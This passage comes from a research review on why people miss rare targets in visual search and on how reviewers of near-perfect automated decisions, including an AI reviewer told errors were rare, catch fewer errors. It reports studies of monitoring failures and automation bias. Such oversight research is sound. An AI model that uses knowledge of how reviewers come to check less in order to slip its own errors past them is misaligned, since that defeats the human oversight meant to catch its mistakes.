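Waldo was present in half of these scenes, so Diaz and colleagues have not shown that the method works when targets are rare. If the rates stayed the same at 1% prevalence, each extra target found would come with about 38 false alarms. There is also reason to doubt that the method would remove the low-prevalence effect, which persisted when Hout and colleagues showed images in streams. The method may be useful when a search must be very fast, but a radiologist who can take a minute would benefit less and would no longer see the whole breast at once.

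Highlighting every place where a target could be may work better than tracking the eyes. In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025) drew yellow boxes around all 24 letters in noisy displays. The 20 students searching for a T missed fewer of the faintest ones, mainly because they looked at letters they would otherwise have skipped. The boxes made no reliable difference for clearer Ts. Half of the displays contained a T, so this remedy also needs testing with rare targets. In a suitcase or a mammogram, software would have to decide where to draw the boxes, and it could fail to box the target.

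### Asking which item looks most like a target

The largest reduction in the effect came from asking people to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not the target was there. Taylor, Hilchey and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, across three experiments with 125 adults in total. The effect shrank greatly, and people often picked the target when it was there. They needed no training.

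Asking people to pick the most suspicious item in each display removes the answer "absent", so they can't give it early or out of habit. They also don't need to decide whether an item is suspicious enough to report, only whether it is more suspicious than the others. But they have to pick an item even when there is no target, which at a checkpoint would mean a suspect item in every bag.

Gillies and Kosovicheva (2025) therefore added a second step. People first picked the most similar item, then said whether it was a target. The low-prevalence effect returned in their yes-or-no answers, as Becker and colleagues report. This suggests that people still demand more evidence before they call something a rare target, even if the first question makes them compare the items properly.

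The method could still be useful if someone or something else made the second decision. For example, a screener could mark one item per bag for another person to judge. But that person would see a weapon just as rarely and would probably become strict too. Knowing where to look could make up for this, but nobody has tested whether it is enough.

### Adding a second searcher

A second searcher adds nothing if both people miss the same targets, but if each misses 30% and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 9%. Chen and Howe report that pairs in the 2007 experiment did no better than their better member, while Kunar and colleagues list the experiment among those in which double reading reduced the effect. Both could be right if pairs missed fewer targets than the average searcher but no fewer than the better one. A 2021 study by Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips found that double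 reading reduced misses.

The rule for combining the answers matters too. The table assumes three people whose errors are unrelated.

| Error rate of one person | When two of the three must flag a case | When any one of the three can flag it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% misses | 22% misses | 3% misses |
| 60% misses | 65% misses | 22% misses |
| 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 14% false alarms |

A majority vote increases misses once each person misses more than half of the targets. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data from students who judged whether photographs of white blood cells showed blasts, the cancerous cells in the set. When 10% of the cells were blasts, students missed 51% of them on average, and majority votes of seven students missed more. Adding voters raised the miss rate further. When 25%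 of the cells were blasts, majority votes missed fewer than individuals did.

Letting any one person flag a case avoids this problem, but false alarms add up. A third reader can remove some of them, as in Victoria, but may also reject real cancers. Double reading is routine in some breast screening, so it is practical there. At a checkpoint, it would need twice as many screeners or twice as much time.

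### Pay, pledges and better searchers

Higher pay for finding rarer targets can shrink the effect, as it did in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*. An employer can't reward a screener for every weapon found, because nobody knows how many there were, but it could reward performance on inserted cases. Rewarding hits alone would encourage false alarms.

Kunar and colleagues tested cheaper ways to motivate people. In one experiment, 20 volunteers read that finding rare targets mattered for cancer screening and airport security, then signed a pledge to search as well as they could. When searching for Ts among Ls, they missed fewer targets than 20 others who did neither, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity was higher, and their false alarms did not clearly change. It isn't clear whether signing the pledge helped, because the same people read the text and signed.

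The same pledge had no detectable effect when people searched mammograms for cancers. Kunar and colleagues suggest that medical images may already motivate people. But with 20 people in each group, the two results do not differ reliably, so the pledge may have a similar, modest effect in both tasks. In another experiment, a more emotive text about the dangers of missed cancers and wrong diagnoses reduced misses in the mammogram search by about 0.9 standard deviations compared with a neutral text. The emotive text made people's criteria more lenient, with no detectable rise in false alarms.

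These volunteers each did only one session. A radiologist who reads thousands of cases a year already knows why cancers matter, and would probably stop noticing a daily reminder. The experiments also had no condition with common targets, so although misses fell at 4% prevalence, we can't tell whether the gap between rare and common targets narrowed.

Employers could instead choose people who already search well. In Peltier and Becker's study of individual differences, students who took longer to answer "absent" tended to be better at finding rare targets. If search time and score had a correlation of 0.75, for example, and both followed bell curves, choosing the slower half of a group would raise the average score by about 0.6 standard deviations, but it would also slow the queue. A test would have to last long enough for candidates to settle into their usual habits, since anyone can search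 carefully for ten minutes. Kunar and colleagues cite research showing that older adults have a smaller low-prevalence effect, apparently because they search longer before giving up.

### Correcting the answers afterwards

When a decision can wait, an organisation can correct for people's reluctance to report targets afterwards instead of trying to change it. Epping and colleagues tested this on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were blasts. Two-thirds of the images simulated real work. Of these, 20% showed blasts, and participants received no feedback on their answers. The other third had known answers, and participants received feedback on them and won prizes based on how they did.

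The researchers varied the share of blasts among the images with feedback (20% or 50%) and whether people answered yes or no or gave a probability. When the share was 50%, people missed fewer blasts in the work images but made more false alarms, even though blasts still made up 20% of the work images. This resembles the bursts of 2007, but the platform already needed images with known answers to score people, so it could easily change their mix.

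The probabilities allowed a further correction, called recalibration. It replaces a stated probability p with a new value f, using

ln[f / (1 − f)] = α · ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

The researchers chose α and β so that the new values matched the known answers as closely as possible. If α were 3 and β were 2.8, a stated 10% would become 2%, a stated 36% would become about 75%, and any image rated above about 28% would count as a blast.

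The researchers applied the correction to each person's answers, then to the average of nine people's corrected answers. In these results, 20% of the feedback images were blasts.

| Whose answers | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, recalibrated | about 60% | about 3% |
| Nine people answering yes or no | 28% | below 3% |
| Nine people, recalibrated individually | about 55% | below 3% |
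| Nine people, recalibrated individually and as a group | about 9% | about 3% |

Recalibrating individuals made their probability estimates more accurate, but it also made them miss more blasts. When blasts are uncommon and the evidence is weak, an accurate probability is rarely above 50%, so people who treat misses and false alarms as equally bad will miss many blasts. One person's uncorrected answers imply a d′ of about 1.5. At that d′, the earlier formula for the fewest total errors gives a miss rate of 58% and a false alarm rate of 5%, close to what the researchers found.

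The average estimate from nine such people is too cautious, because each gives a low probability without knowing that the others are also suspicious. About three-quarters of the images with an average estimate between 29% and 43% were blasts. Recalibrating the average corrected this.

As long as α is positive, recalibration cannot change which of two images a group finds more suspicious, so the second correction only moved the cut-off. The low false alarm rate came from combining nine people's judgements. The corrected group had a d′ of about 3.2, roughly twice that of one person. A checkpoint with one screener per bag could move the cut-off in the same way, but would have many more false alarms.

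The corrections also improved image classifiers trained on the labels. Classifiers trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the labels themselves had missed, and those trained on the fully recalibrated labels missed the fewest. Correcting labels this way is one of the more practical remedies for a company that labels rare events, because the company can take the time to collect several opinions.

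The correction would be harder to use when targets are much rarer than 20%, because fitting it takes enough known targets to estimate α and β. At 0.1% prevalence, finding 100 targets would mean checking 100,000 cases. An organisation could add known targets to the set instead, but would then have to adjust the probabilities for the lower prevalence in its real work. Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of known cases, one with realistic prevalence to measure errors and another with more targets to give feedback.

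## Reviewing automated decisions that are almost always correct

In many workplaces, a person checks decisions that a machine has already made, such as a grade, a reading of a mammogram or a set of loan documents. The reviewer is there to catch the machine's errors, and a good machine makes few. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall, chief AI officer at George Washington University's business school, says that our brains "just aren't good at finding a one-in-a-million error". The research on rare targets suggests a more precise version of this worry:

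1. A reviewer looks for the machine's errors, so those errors are the reviewer's targets.
2. As the machine improves, its errors become rarer.
3. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer.
4. A reviewer will therefore catch a smaller share of the errors as the machine improves.

Here, prevalence is the machine's error rate. A miss is an error the reviewer lets stand, and a false alarm is a correct decision the reviewer overturns.

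We can illustrate the possible effect on 10,000 decisions with Fleck and Mitroff's miss rates for volunteers who could not correct their answers.

| | Machine wrong 10% of the time | Machine wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,000 | 200 |
| Reviewer's miss rate | 19% | 31% |
| Errors caught | 810 | 138 |
| Errors that slip through | 190 | 62 |

The machine makes a fifth as many errors, but the number the reviewer misses falls only to about a third of what it was. If the reviewer still missed 19% of errors, that number would be 38 instead of 62. These rates come from ten people looking for tools among toys, so they illustrate the argument but can't be used to predict how any real reviewer would perform.

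Even in this illustration, the more accurate machine is clearly preferable. An increase in the reviewer's miss rate could cancel out the improvement only if the miss rate rose by the same factor as the machine's error rate fell, and it can't exceed 100%. A machine that was wrong 0.62% of the time would let through 62 errors in 10,000 decisions with no reviewer.

### How much checking a better machine deserves

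The ideal stopping rule for searches has a counterpart for checking a machine's work. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long someone should check a draft that contains at most one error that matters, again assuming a constant chance of finding it from minute to minute. Finding an error takes κ minutes on average. An error costs R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and c minutes if it slips through. For a machine with an error rate of q, the best checking time is

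V = κ · ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

Checking isn't worth the time if the error rate, q, is below the threshold q†. Lijo's example uses 5 minutes to check for an error, 10 minutes to repair it and 600 minutes to deal with a missed one, so q† is about 0.85%. The table applies the formula to several error rates.

| Machine's error rate | Best checking time per draft | Share of errors missed | Errors that slip through per 10,000 drafts |
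|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5% | 85 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 85 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 85 |
| 0.5% | None | 100% | 50 |

A better machine saves this ideal reviewer time but does not reduce the errors that slip through until the machine is good enough to need no checking. This effect is much stronger than the one Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers showed. If reviewers can stop as soon as they find an error, the result is the same as under the ideal stopping rule for searches, and slightly more errors slip through as the machine improves.

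To use the formula, the reviewer has to know the machine's error rate. In Lijo's example, if the true error rate is above 8.5%, a reviewer who thinks the machine is ten times as reliable as it is saves about 12 minutes per draft but lets through ten times as many errors. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts thoroughly and find no errors.

### How reviewing differs from searching

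A machine can make many errors overall while rarely making its worst ones. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence*, a systematic review of AI in breast screening, includes a study of 114,421 examinations in which the AI wrongly flagged 41,909, more than a third, and missed 105 cancers. A person checking only the examinations it had passed as normal would encounter a missed cancer in roughly one in 700. Someone who reviewed every examination would see errors often but missed cancers rarely, much like the players of Airport Scanner, who often found prohibited items but still missed most of the ultra-rare ones.

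As a machine improves, its remaining errors may also differ in kind. In another study in the same review, the AI missed seven cancers in 9,581 examinations, six of them in women with dense breasts, where tumours are harder to see. Seven cases are too few to support a general rule. But if better machines fail mainly on cases that are also hard for people, reviewers will miss a larger share of the errors, even if rarity has no effect on the reviewers. If the remaining errors are strange ones that people spot easily, the miss rate could fall.

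#### Little or no feedback

Reviewers who approve a wrong decision often never find out. This should weaken the effect, since the pooled experiments showed a larger shift towards "absent" when people learned after every trial whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues also describe several tasks in which the effect depended on feedback. It appeared only with feedback in a 2024 experiment with videos of road hazards, and when people compared photographs of unfamiliar faces. When novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells, low prevalence made both groups stricter about calling a cell cancerous if they got feedback, but did not reliably change their criterion without it.

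The low-prevalence effect can occur without feedback, however. Kunar and colleagues asked 24 volunteers to look for a cancer in mammograms, giving them no feedback but telling them how common cancers would be. The volunteers missed a larger share of cancers at 2% prevalence than at 50%, even after correcting their own wrong keypresses. Telling a reviewer that a machine is 98% accurate similarly tells them how common its errors are, so the effect may be stronger for reviewers who know the machine's record than for those who have to guess it.

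#### The machine's answer comes first

Unlike someone doing an ordinary search, a reviewer usually sees the machine's decision before forming an opinion. This may affect where they look and what they accept.

Computer-aided detection is software that marks suspicious areas of a medical image. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested whether it matters if people see these marks from the start or only after searching the image themselves. Volunteers searched mammograms, 10% of which contained a cancer, and red boxes served as the computer's marks. Of the 100 cancers, 60 were marked correctly, 20 had a box in the wrong place, and 20 had no box.

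In one experiment, 20 people either saw the computer's boxes immediately or judged the mammogram first, then saw the boxes and answered again. They missed fewer cancers when they judged the mammogram first, especially when the box was in the wrong place, and made no more false alarms. In a separate experiment, volunteers could choose whether to see the boxes, and asked for them on only 34% of trials. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, but their false alarm rate was 17% instead of 30%.

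People who judge a case before seeing the computer's assessment may still search it carelessly. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people looked at less of an image on their first pass if they knew the computer's marks would follow. Judging first can also add a lot of work. A radiologist has to look at the mammogram anyway, but a bank employee who assessed every loan before seeing the machine's assessment would save little time by using the machine.

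#### Errors in text

Most research on rare targets uses images, whereas many reviewers check text or numbers. An error in text may be an omission. If a clinical note leaves out a patient's allergy, for example, every sentence in the note can still be correct, and a reviewer can notice the error only by comparing the note with the consultation.

Language models often miss such omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers transcripts of medical consultations and pairs of notes, one accurate and one with a single error. The eight versions of the reviewer gave the faulty note a lower score in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50–63% when it was an omission, where 50% is chance. Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one.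 The best such method still found only 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the accurate notes.

Physicians may not be especially prone to missing omissions. In a 2025 experiment by Biro's group, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians checking AI-drafted messages caught planted omissions about as often as factual errors. The experiment compared kinds of error, so it cannot show whether physicians miss more errors when errors are rare. Readers can stop too early or demand too much evidence before objecting, as people searching images do, but the size of the low-prevalence effect in images is a poor guide to its size in text.

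### Deference to the machine

A reviewer may also accept a wrong answer because a machine gave it. This deference, often called automation bias, differs from the low-prevalence effect because it explains why a miss rate is high but not, by itself, why the rate would rise as errors become rarer. A reviewer who approved everything would miss every error, whether the machine was wrong half the time or once in a thousand decisions. The two problems could still be linked, because people may trust a machine more after seeing it succeed many times.

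Most experiments on deference use machines that are wrong quite often, because this produces many errors to study in a short session. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists AI suggestions for mammograms, and 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. Accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong, as it did in other experiments that Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Maxwell-Armstrong, James and Chen, in *Automation bias in action*, had ten British breast-screening readers assess 60 cases with an AI that was wrong on 28 of them. Rarity is unlikely to explain why people miss errors this common. But people who see frequent errors may learn to distrust the machine, so these experiments could understate how much people defer to one that is almost always right.

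Reviewers can defer even when they have nothing to search for. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's five answers to an exercise, each already labelled correct or incorrect. Every teacher also saw a wrong proposed score of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed to either a colleague or an AI. The fair score was 8 for some teachers, making the proposed score too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient. The teachers then gave their own score.

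When the proposed score was too harsh, teachers' own scores were on average 1.39 points from the fair score if the proposal came from a colleague and 1.59 points if it came from an AI. In the researchers' regression, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed score was too lenient, the source made no reliable difference. Each teacher saw only one score, so none could learn how often the AI was wrong. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can defer to an AI without having learned from experience that its errors are rare. It also shows that deference depends on the kind of error.

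Reviewers do not always defer more to machines than to people. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after a first reading by either an AI or another radiologist. They could accept or reject the first reader's marks, or add their own. The table combines the results for AI and human first readers.

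| First reading | Number of readings | Second reader reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) |
| False alarm | 394 | 193 (49%) |
| Found a cancer | 316 | 13 (4%) |
| Correctly found no cancer | 998 | 55 (6%) |

The odds that second readers would overturn a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a person, mainly because they rejected more of the AI's false alarms. They were also more likely to correct errors if they knew whether a person or the AI had done the first reading. But they also rejected 13 correct cancer findings, all of which came from the AI.

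About a quarter of the first readings were wrong, so these errors were not rare either. The AI also raised more false alarms than the human first readers, and some of these may have been easy to recognise. Second readers rejected 63% of its marks on harmless large calcium deposits but only 21% of its marks on benign masses. The study therefore does not show that radiologists would be equally sceptical of an AI whose mistakes were rare or subtler.

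Even when reviewers defer too much, AI assistance can improve the overall result. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. It reduced the reading workload by 44%, and cancers found between screenings were no more common. Radiologists might catch a smaller share of the cancers that the AI misses and still find more cancers overall. The trial compared two whole screening methods, so its results don't measure how well the radiologists caught the AI's errors.

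### Experiments in which machine errors became rarer

Testing the prediction requires an experiment that varies how often the machine is wrong and measures how many of its errors people catch at each level. Kunar and colleagues came closest in a second experiment with mammograms. Another 24 volunteers each looked for a cancer at both 50% and 2% prevalence, helped by a computer that drew red boxes.

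| | 50% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms searched | 200 | 5,000 |
| Cancers inside a box | 60 | 60 |
| Cancers with the box in the wrong place | 20 | 20 |
| Cancers with no box | 20 | 20 |
| Healthy mammograms with a box | 24 | 1,170 |
| Healthy mammograms with no box | 76 | 3,730 |
| Share of all mammograms in which the computer missed a cancer | 20% | 0.8% |

People missed more cancers at 2% prevalence. The increase was smallest when a box marked the cancer, larger when the box was in the wrong place, and largest when there was no box. At 2% prevalence, people missed about 25% of the cancers that had no box. They missed a larger share of the computer's errors when those errors were rarer, which is consistent with the argument.

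Kunar and colleagues attribute the misses to over-reliance on the computer. People missed more of the cancers without a box than the earlier group did when searching without a computer. But cancers were also rarer in the mammograms without a box. At 2% overall prevalence, only 20 of those 3,750 mammograms contained a cancer, or about 0.5%, which is roughly a quarter of the overall rate. People may have searched them less thoroughly because they deferred to the computer, because cancers were so rare, or both.

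The result did not hold in a harder version of the task. Volunteers looked for any of four cancerous and four benign masses, which appeared in 50% or 4% of the mammograms. The computer missed a mass in 20% of the mammograms at the higher prevalence and 1.6% at the lower. People working without the computer had missed a larger share of the masses when masses were rare, but prevalence made no detectable difference when people used it.

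The 24 volunteers in this experiment had done far more searches at low prevalence, so their habits might have carried over to the 50% condition. The researchers then tested a new group at 50% prevalence only, but still found no difference between the two conditions. They suggest that people relied on the computer so heavily in this difficult task that they missed many masses at either prevalence. If so, heavy reliance on a computer can hide any additional effect of rarity.

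These experiments also differ from the argument because the computer did not get better at finding cancers. It missed 40% of them at both prevalences, so its misses became rarer only because cancers did. It was also far from almost always correct. Including false marks, it was wrong on 32% of the mammograms at 50% prevalence and 24% at 2%. Reviewers might respond differently to a machine that had actually improved, because it would also deserve more trust.

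#### Improving the computer while cancers stay equally rare

A later study, *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* (Kunar, Montana and Watson, 2024), varied the computer's accuracy instead. About 600 people each searched 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained a cancer, with a simulated AI system. Depending on the group, the system correctly marked four, eight or ten of the cancers, so it missed a cancer in 4%, 2% or 1% of all mammograms. In every group, it also wrongly marked 47 of the 188 healthy mammograms.

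People missed fewer cancers overall when the system was better. This is consistent with the prediction, because a better system marks more cancers, and people rarely miss marked cancers. The table shows two imaginary groups who always miss 10% of marked cancers. One group misses a constant share of unmarked cancers, while the other misses a growing share.

| Cancers marked correctly | Unmarked cancers missed, constant | All cancers missed | Unmarked cancers missed, growing | All cancers missed |
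|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 30% | 23% | 30% | 23% |
| 8 of 12 | 30% | 17% | 40% | 20% |
| 10 of 12 | 30% | 13% | 50% | 17% |

The total includes misses from both groups, so it cannot show whether people caught a smaller share of the system's errors. Finding out requires a separate miss rate for the cancers the system failed to mark correctly. Someone could calculate this rate from the researchers' public data, but with the best system, each person saw only two such cancers.

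Half of the groups were told how accurate the system was. This did not change how many cancers they missed, but it led to more false alarms, except with the most accurate system. Publishing a machine's error rate may therefore do little to help reviewers catch what it misses.

A warning can do more, although perhaps not when targets are rare. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) strongly warned some volunteers that the computer could cause them to miss cancers. When half of the mammograms contained a mass, the warning reduced both false alarms and misses caused by misplaced marks. When 10% did, it reduced false alarms but not misses. The two results come from separate experiments, so the difference is only suggestive.

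#### An AI reviewer that believes errors are rare

Lijo tested an AI as the reviewer, which made it possible to control what the reviewer believed about the error rate. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, checked short briefs in which another model gave three financial figures for each of three companies. Each brief contained either no errors or one wrong figure that the experimenter had planted. The reviewer could look up any of the nine figures in the company's accounts. According to its instructions, each lookup took three minutes and a missed error wasted ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error.

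When told the true error rate, the reviewer nearly always checked every figure in a brief or none. At an error rate of 2%, it checked none in three-quarters of the briefs. At 5%, it checked every figure in about half the briefs, and at 10% or more, it did so in all of them.

In another part of the experiment, 12 of 40 briefs contained an error. The reviewer caught all 12 when told the true error rate, 30%, but only three when told the rate was 3%. It caught five when also told to treat that rate as unverified. Whenever the reviewer looked up a figure that exposed an error, it corrected the error, so the misses came entirely from checking less. In a human search, this would correspond to a lower quitting threshold rather than a stricter criterion.

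This is clear evidence that a reviewer that expects few errors can catch fewer of them. But the reviewer was following costs written into its instructions, so the result is only weak evidence of how people behave. The part with true error rates included no faulty briefs at the 2% rate and only one at 5%, too few to measure how often the reviewer misses rare errors.

#### Which studies test the prediction

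| Study | How often the machine was wrong | Did error frequency vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 suggestions | No |
| Goulas and colleagues | Every score shown | No |
| Sossavi and colleagues | About a quarter of first readings, by AI or radiologist | Not deliberately |
| Kunar and colleagues, one type of cancer | Missed a cancer in 20% or 0.8% of mammograms | Yes, because cancers became rarer |
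| Kunar and colleagues, several types of mass | Missed a mass in 20% or 1.6% of mammograms | Yes, because masses became rarer |
| Kunar and colleagues, systems of different quality | Missed a cancer in 4%, 2% or 1% of mammograms | Yes, but the published totals combine marked and unmarked cancers |
| Lijo, AI reviewer | Stated rates from 2% upwards | Yes, but with almost no errors at the lowest rates |

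Only the two experiments with rarer cancers or masses tested clearly different frequencies and measured how many of the computer's misses people caught at each. Only one supports the prediction. Both used untrained volunteers and a computer that often drew boxes in the wrong place, so neither closely resembles the work of a professional checking a machine that is right 99% of the time.

### An experiment to separate deference from rarity

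A suitable experiment would independently vary the error rate and who reviewers are told made the decisions. Suppose each reviewer checks 400 decisions, of which either 20% or 1% are wrong. At each error rate, the researchers tell half of the reviewers that an AI made the decisions and the other half that a human colleague did. In all four groups, the same four errors appear at the same points in the second half of the session, and the researchers compare how many reviewers miss them. Since these errors are identical across groups, differences in their difficulty could not explain the result.

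The table shows the pattern that each explanation predicts, with invented miss rates.

| Explanation | AI, 20% wrong | AI, 1% wrong | Colleague, 20% wrong | Colleague, 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater deference to the AI only | 45% | 45% | 30% | 30% |
| Rarity only | 30% | 45% | 30% | 45% |
| Both, acting separately | 45% | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Rarity, plus trust in the AI that grows with its record | 30% | 60% | 30% | 45% |

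A fifth group would judge the same cases without seeing anyone's decision. If 30% of them also got the test cases wrong, a 30% miss rate among the reviewers would reflect the difficulty of the cases, not deference. The researchers would also need to count how often reviewers overturned correct decisions, to tell whether they were using a stricter criterion or checking less thoroughly.

With 200 reviewers in each group, the four test errors would produce 800 answers per group, which should be enough to detect a difference of about ten percentage points. Half of each group could get feedback, to test whether the effect depends on it.

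An employer could run a simpler version by planting errors among real decisions, much like the probe trials used in visual search. A consultant quoted by American Banker recommends this for banks. But planting errors raises their prevalence. If a machine makes ten errors in 10,000 decisions and the employer plants 20 more, errors become three times as common. This may help reviewers stay alert, but the test could then understate how often they missed errors before testing began.
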